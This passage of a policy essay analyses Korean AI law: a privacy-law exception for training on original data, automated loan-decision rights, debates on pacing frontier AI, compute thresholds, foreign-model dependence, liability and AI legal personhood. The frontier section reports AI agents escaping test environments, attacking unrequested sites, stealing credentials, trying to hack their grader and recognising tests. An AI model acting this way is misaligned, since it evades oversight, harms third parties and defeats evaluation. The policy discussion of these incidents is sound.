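On 20 August 2026 the Assembly passed an amendment to PIPA that comes close to the first of Choi's three proposals. It goes further in one respect, because it is permanent while the sandbox is temporary. There is no evidence that his testimony led to it. According to ZDNet Korea's report on the vote, the Assembly merged two bills, from Min Byung-deok in January 2025 and Koh Dong-jin in March 2025. The government promulgated the amendment on 8 September, the day Choi's column appeared, but the column doesn't mention it.

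Suppose a company has lawfully collected street video to steer its delivery robots and now wants to train a new model on it. Blurring the faces would hide where pedestrians are looking, which helps a robot predict where they will walk. The company applies to the regulator and has to show four things:

- anonymised or pseudonymised video won't do the job
- the required safeguards are in place
- the purpose includes the public interest, a social benefit, or protecting the interests of the people in the data or of others
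- the risk of unfairly harming anyone's interests is markedly low

Hwang says all four conditions must be met, although the regulator's unofficial English translation puts an "or" between the need for original data and the public interest.

If the data is sensitive enough, the company must also assess the risks beforehand. The regulator then has 30 days to decide, or 15 if it has already ruled on a similar case, and it can attach conditions. The company must disclose the use in its privacy policy. It must also start within six months unless it has a good reason not to, or the regulator can restrict the processing, as Jang Yu-mi (2026) explains in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행*. Under a draft decree that the regulator published on 23 November, the company would have to appoint a person in charge and destroy the data once it no longer needs it, Segye Ilbo reported, though destroying the video won't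 remove what the model learned from it.

Choi's objection to treating data protection and data use as zero-sum often holds, because a developer loses nothing by protecting people if pseudonymised data trains the model just as well. But the new exception covers only cases where removing people's identities ruins the data, and in those cases the two aims do conflict. KLRI recommends techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. These techniques can reduce the conflict, but someone still has to decide how much privacy to give up for a better robot.

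KLRI also reports objections to using original data without consent. Critics ask why developers need original data when they can already use pseudonymised data, and whether such a broad exception might make the rest of PIPA ineffective. They also doubt that anyone can judge "public interest" or "social interest" concretely. Almost any company can describe a social benefit of its product, and the law doesn't exclude commercial projects.

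Yet KLRI also expects most companies to find it very difficult to show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not be enough. If so, the exception will be narrow, and the critics are worried about the wrong condition. The EU has an even narrower exception, which lets developers reuse personal data inside an official AI sandbox. KLRI reports criticism that the sandbox's limits make it practically impossible to build a general-purpose model there. That is a fair argument for going further, as Choi wants, though a rule that suits delivery robots may not suit general-purpose models.

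The regulator will mostly determine how wide the Korean exception becomes, which troubles Kyoungsic Min, the IAPP's country leader for South Korea. In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (2026), Min argues that the amendment moves the decision from accountable companies, working within enforceable limits, to the regulator, and asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" The regulator has to publish how the scheme is operating, which helps. But 30 days is not long to test a company's claim that only original data will work, and KLRI warns that the regulator needs more specialist staff to review applications and check on companies afterwards.

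Yoo's question about where to complain matters more once consent is no longer required, because a pedestrian in the robot's video may never learn that anyone used it. In its privacy plan for 2027 to 2029, the government promises a one-stop system of redress alongside wider use of personal data for training, according to iNews24. The Assembly has already passed the exception for developers, but the redress system is still a policy commitment.

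Two other bills deal with training data outside PIPA. On 26 June 2026 Lee Hun-gi of the Democratic Party proposed adding to the AI Basic Act the principle that developers may use training data that isn't personal information. Ahn Se-jun reports that the bill aims to fill the gap left by PIPA, which doesn't directly regulate such data. The bill might reassure a company training on machine readings or weather records. The principle is harder to apply to text from the web, because a single page can mix personal and other information, and a novel with no personal data may still be under copyright. According to KLRI, a bill from Kim Tae-nyeon would support a market in training data through better valuation and standard contracts. Choi's copyright proposal also involves payment, but in a market owners can still refuse to let their data be used.

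### A loan refusal under Article 37-2

Article 37-2 of PIPA, added by the 2023 revision, sets out rights over automated decisions and took effect on 15 March 2024. There is little record of Choi's view of it. In his column he promises to write about the rights of individuals facing algorithmic decisions, but he does not say whether the current rights are adequate.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan through a bank's app. A model scores her income and payment history, and the app refuses her because the score falls below the bank's threshold. No employee sees the application. Article 37-2 covers this refusal because it applies to decisions made by processing personal information with a "completely automated system". Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision* reproduces the article in English. The article excludes automatic rulings by government authorities under a separate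 administrative law, but that exclusion doesn't apply here because the bank isn't a government authority.

She can therefore ask the bank to explain the decision. She can also ask for a review, according to Ius Laboris' *New data protection rules in South Korea* (2024), by the Korean law firm Yulchon. Whether or not she asks, the bank must publish its criteria and procedures for automated decisions in a form that people can easily check.

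Refusing to accept the decision is harder, because the decision must significantly affect her rights or duties, and a bank could argue that nobody has a right to a loan. She would have a good reply, which is that the AI Basic Act lists loan assessment as a high-impact area. If her refusal succeeds, the bank must stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a person redo it, unless it has a compelling reason not to. That person may look at the same payment history and turn her down again.

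But she probably won't get that far, because the right to refuse doesn't apply when the bank makes the decision on the basis of her consent, a legal duty, or a contract with her, including steps she requests before signing one. A loan application normally involves consent or a prospective contract, and often both. So under the article's wording, the typical borrower can demand an explanation but can't reject the automated decision. Choi criticises reliance on consent in data collection, but consent has a different effect here, since an applicant who agrees to the processing can lose a right she would otherwise have had. A real case would also fall under the *Credit Information Use and Protection Act*, which covers information used to judge a person's credit and may give her rights beyond those in PIPA.

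Suppose the model produces the same score, but a loan officer looks at it and confirms the refusal. The system is no longer completely automated, so Article 37-2 doesn't apply, and the applicant loses both the right to refuse the decision and the right to an explanation under it. If the officer really reconsiders the application, losing the right to refuse makes some sense, because refusing the automated decision would probably have got her a human one at most. But she might still want to know why she was turned down, and the officer may not know why the model gave her a low score.

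The article doesn't specify how much the officer must do. An officer who confirms 300 refusals in an eight-hour day has just over a minute and a half for each. The ministry's guideline on high-impact AI takes into account whether human involvement is real. Under the same approach here, a routine click would count as part of an automated decision. Otherwise, a bank could avoid explaining its refusals by having an employee routinely confirm them.

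## Frontier models, responsibility and legal personhood for AI

Choi wrote about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in his second ZDNet Korea column, *프런티어 AI 시대, 한국 답은 검증 가능한 가속* ("In the age of frontier AI, Korea's answer is verifiable acceleration"), published on 20 September 2026. He was replying to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, who had called eight days earlier for the industry to slow down.

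### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

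He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic took the first step by itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that its evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

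Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called a pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

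### Warnings and evidence

Choi fairly describes the first essay as a plan to gain time for checking rather than to halt development. He places it in a line of earlier warnings from the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000, Stephen Hawking in 2014 and the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. None of the predicted catastrophes had happened by September 2026, but Choi doesn't conclude that the warnings were wrong. He argues that the fears of people who work at the frontier carry weight but aren't scientific fact, so an expert's warning is one piece of evidence among others. He also thinks that being able to imagine the worst isn't enough to justify restricting development.

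He then sorts risks by the evidence for them. He wants specific rules immediately for cyberattacks, synthetic media, fraud and malfunctions, which have already done measurable harm. The evidence for a future catastrophe still depends heavily on models, controlled experiments, theory and thought experiments, so he wants continued research and preventive preparation for that risk.

Choi's main authority is the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts worked on. The report did find that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but it added that they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Choi leaves out that second finding. The report also came out in February, before the incidents that alarmed Amodei.

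Those incidents don't fit neatly into either of Choi's groups. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists several from the summer: OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. Some of this became public only after Choi's column, but the Hugging Face attack was already well known and he doesn't discuss it. Agents acting outside their developer's control are now a demonstrated harm, though so far a small one, so by Choi's own rule they should be regulated now. Amodei's botnet is still a forecast, and Choi is right to treat it as one.

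Choi notes that the thalidomide disaster led to stricter testing of medicines before sale, and that accident investigations and black boxes made aviation safer. He wants AI developers to "fail small" and recover quickly in the same way. But thalidomide harmed thousands of children before the rules changed, and this approach works only if the first serious failure leaves people able to learn from it.

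### Who gains from a pause

Choi also suspects that the calls to slow down and the calls to speed up would both keep the United States ahead. According to Choi, Amodei wants to restrict chip exports to China so that the American lead grows over the next three to five years. Choi doubts that leading companies would stop their internal research. If they continued it, uneven pauses and certification rules would increase their technical advantage and act as trade barriers against latecomers such as Korea.

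The first part of this has considerable support. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI, and credits export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power. Parrack, who supports pacing, estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power. The US could spend twice as much as China on research, spend the rest on safety and security, and still extend its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently second. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

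A pause would not necessarily hurt Korea. If the leaders slow down and Korean developers don't, Korea catches up. Korea loses only if the limits also bind its own companies or if the leaders continue in private, which Amodei's embedded evaluators are partly meant to detect. The worry about certification is better founded, because a fixed testing cost burdens a small developer more than a large one. But Choi's alternative also involves a lot of testing, which Korean start-ups would have to pay for.

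### Verifiable acceleration

Choi proposes that Korea pursue "verifiable acceleration", which means developing AI quickly while building equal capacity to test, monitor and correct it. He wants to base this approach on the AI Basic Act, which already contains parts of it for very large models.

| | What Choi wants | Closest duty in the AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Tests based on a model's capabilities and impact; independent red teams (testers who attack the system to find weaknesses); third-party verification; privacy and cybersecurity assessments; release in stages | The developer assesses and reduces risks itself |
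| After release | Continuous monitoring; reports of serious incidents; logs that others can audit; fast rollback and recall; relief for victims | The developer monitors and handles safety incidents; the ministry can order a company to stop |
| National capacity | Outside evaluators with access to the actual model and the development process | The developer sends its results to the minister |

He also wants companies to get the basics right, such as fast patching, multi-factor authentication, backups, and giving each program only the access it needs. The title of his 5 October column, "What AI has changed is speed, not the basics", suggests the same emphasis. A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would turn part of this into law by requiring operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance, Ahn Se-jun reports.

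Choi and Amodei are closer than their slogans suggest. Both want outsiders to see the development process as well as the finished product. They differ on what to do if testing can't keep up with development. Amodei would slow development until it can. Choi wants to speed up both, and his column doesn't say what to do if testing still falls behind. He must accept some delay, since a test before release is pointless if a model that fails it is released on schedule anyway. But he doesn't say who could order the delay or how long it could last.

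Testing before release also comes too late for some harms. Lee Seong-yeop (2026), in *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* ("The need for AI pacing and whether it can work"), writes that agents in an OpenAI security test stole Hugging Face users' credentials in May, and that in July several agents got around the controls of their test environment and broke into the site's systems. The tests caused the harm in these cases. Evaluators with access to development might have caught the problem, which makes such access the most important item in Choi's list. The Safety Report gives another reason not to rely too heavily on tests, which is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

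Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Choi's plan depends on the same assumption and allows less time for the work.

### Computing power and dangerous models

Choi thinks lawmakers shouldn't base rules only on the amount of computing or the label "frontier AI". He wants them to also consider what a model can do, how autonomously it acts, how its developer releases it, where people use it and whom it affects. He argues that a model's safety can't be separated from the context of its use.

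The AI Basic Act's computing threshold for very large models has two further conditions, so Choi's criticism applies to it only in part. The gap is below the threshold, where the duties for this class don't apply however dangerous a model is. One way to build such a model is distillation, which means training it on the output of a stronger model. The new model can take on many of the stronger one's abilities for a fraction of the computing. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic says Chinese rivals are using distillation without permission to catch up.

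Computing power is still a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test what a model does until it exists. Testing every small model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and mostly a waste of time. A threshold therefore makes sense as a first screen, provided the government can also regulate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

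Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party proposed something like this on 3 August 2026. His bill would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its stated reason is that current law contains only general provisions on high-impact AI, but the law also sets duties for very large models. Still, judging models by the danger they pose is closer to Choi's criteria than counting computing operations. The bill would also need the national evaluation capacity that Choi wants, because officials who can't test a model would have to rely on its developer or on rumour. Designating a foreign model also wouldn't give Korea control over the company that made it.

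### Dependence on foreign models

Choi thinks Korea can have sovereign AI while using foreign models, as long as it can check their performance and risks, control where its data goes, and change supplier when necessary. But he also wants several domestic models that rank among the world's best.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. The controls lasted 18 days. The Korea Internet & Security Agency and several Korean chip and telecoms companies, which had been using Anthropic's technology in a cybersecurity programme, lost access overnight. In *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* ("Scattered GPUs can't protect AI sovereignty", 2026), Kim Kyung-jin, a former member of the National Assembly, takes this as proof that Washington can cut off even an ally. Jacob Helberg, the architect of the US-led Pax Silica initiative,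 said the controls were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026). Kang Min-koo, a lawyer and former senior judge, told the Electronic Times in July that the supply could be switched off at any time and that Korea needed at least some capacity of its own.

The episode shows that the dependence is real, and that the ability to switch models is the most important of Choi's three powers in a cut-off. Testing the models and controlling the data wouldn't have restored anyone's access. Switching to another American supplier works only if Washington doesn't restrict that supplier too, so Korea would need a domestic model or one it had already downloaded. Most services could manage with a somewhat weaker model for 18 days. A security agency trying to find flaws before attackers do has a greater need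 for the best model available. The June controls are therefore good evidence that Korea needs a domestic fallback, but weaker evidence that it needs several world-class models.

Kim Kyung-jin wants Korea to pool its chips, money and staff in a single company owned jointly by the state and business. He notes that four American technology companies plan to invest about 725 billion dollars this year, more than 1,000 trillion won, while the science ministry's AI budget for next year is 9.4 trillion won. Telecoms companies, platforms and research institutes each hold a few thousand specialised chips (GPUs), too few to train a frontier model.

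Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that 10,000 Nvidia B200-class chips in one place would be enough to attempt a model like Mythos. By that estimate, the government's 35,000 GPUs would be enough to attempt three models at once, if they were all B200-class and nobody else needed them. Choi doesn't say how Korea would pay for several models, but having only one national model would leave Korean firms with no domestic alternative if it turned out badly.

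The Act would probably apply to any such model. It would take 10,000 B200s roughly four months to reach the computing threshold, at about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation.

### Responsibility for a foreign model

Choi admits that Korea has few ways to regulate American and Chinese developers directly, but he doesn't want Korean deployers to take all the blame. The deployer knows how people use the system, while the developer knows how it trained the model and what risks it found. Choi would therefore assign responsibility according to the information and control each company has, regardless of its legal category.

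Suppose a Korean travel agency builds a booking assistant on an American model and lets it charge customers' cards. If the agency sets no spending limit and the assistant books a 9 million won suite, the agency is responsible, because it decided what the assistant could do. If the agency did set a limit, but the assistant exceeded it because of a flaw in the model that the developer had found in testing and not disclosed, the developer bears most of the responsibility. Dividing responsibility this way is fairer than giving both companies the same duties, as the Act mostly does.

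However, a rule that bases responsibility on what a company knows gives the developer a reason not to run the test. Amodei's sequel, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, would apportion responsibility by fault and hold companies liable when they don't take reasonable care. Under that standard, failing to test can count as fault. Choi could easily adopt it, since he already wants developers to have duties to design safely and disclose risks. The customer would also need to find out which company was at fault, and the logs that Choi wants would help.

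To get information from foreign developers, Choi would make access to the Korean market conditional on sharing evaluation results, testing jointly before release and cooperating afterwards. But if a developer refuses, Korea's only real threat is to block the model, which would do to Korean users what the US did in June. A large developer might doubt that Korea would follow through. A good domestic model would make the threat more credible, which is perhaps the best argument for Choi's view that the ability to develop AI and the ability to check it belong together.

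Choi's rule doesn't settle who should pay the customer when neither company could have foreseen the failure. One possibility is that the AI itself should pay.

### Legal personhood

Choi discussed legal personhood for AI on 21 October 2026 in *AI 법인격, '사람처럼'이 아니라 '사람을 위하여'* ("Legal personhood for AI: not 'like people' but 'for people'"). A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament called for a study of "electronic person" status for autonomous robots, and a Korean bill raised a similar idea. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the AI Basic Act adopted the idea.

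Choi rejects both likeness to humans and superior intelligence as sufficient reasons for legal personhood. The law treats newborn babies and unconscious people as persons, so intelligence has never been the test. He regards legal personhood as something people invented for their own purposes, and asks what purpose giving it to AI would serve.

Choi's main precedent is companies, which the law allows to own property and owe debts because this greatly extends what people can do. His other example is animals. German law has provided since 1990 that animals are not things, and Choi thinks an important reason for giving them a legal status is that it protects people's own humanity. This example is weaker, because German law still applies the rules on things to animals unless a special rule provides otherwise, so they have protection without personhood. Many people would also say the law should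 protect animals because they can suffer, whether or not this benefits humans. Choi's approach would offer little guidance on what people owed to an AI that could suffer, although he does mention AI living alongside humans as part of the earth's ecosystem.

He lists three possible forms:

- a limited status like that of animals
- a special type of corporation for AI
- an entirely new kind of legal person

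Any of them would have to fit into existing law, which he considers harder and more important than inventing the form.

It is also unclear what the legal person would be. One model can run as millions of copies at once, and copying its weights (the numerical settings that training produces) turns one "being" into two. A robot's body may be in a factory while the software that moves it runs in a distant data centre. If one copy of the booking assistant overcharges a customer, the wrongdoer could be that copy, the model behind all the copies, or the agency's whole service. The corporate form avoids much of this difficulty. A register could identify the AI corporation by a number and a bank account, and it would remain the same legal person after an engineer replaced the model. But an ordinary company already has these features, so a new legal form would need some further advantage.

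Choi suggests that the advantage of legal personhood for AI might be financial. The law could assign the income from an AI's work to the AI, and that income could be used to compensate people the AI harms. Part of it could also go toward the costs of adapting to AI, for example when AI replaces people's jobs. He says one might conclude from either use that AI needs personhood for the sake of people.

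The compensation fund would work only if it held enough money to cover the harm. If an AI person has earned 100 million won and causes 1 billion won of harm, its victims are 900 million won short unless they can also sue the companies behind it. Those companies would have an incentive to keep the AI's assets small and let it bear the liability, which would defeat Choi's September rule that responsibility follows information and control. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims without creating a new legal person.

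Choi doesn't endorse any of the three forms and leaves open whether AI should have legal personhood at all. He allows that AI might become a legal subject fully equal to humans in the very distant future, and that a more limited personhood could prove useful before then. He first wants a thorough public debate and social agreement on the purpose and form of AI personhood, and on the rights and duties that would come with it.
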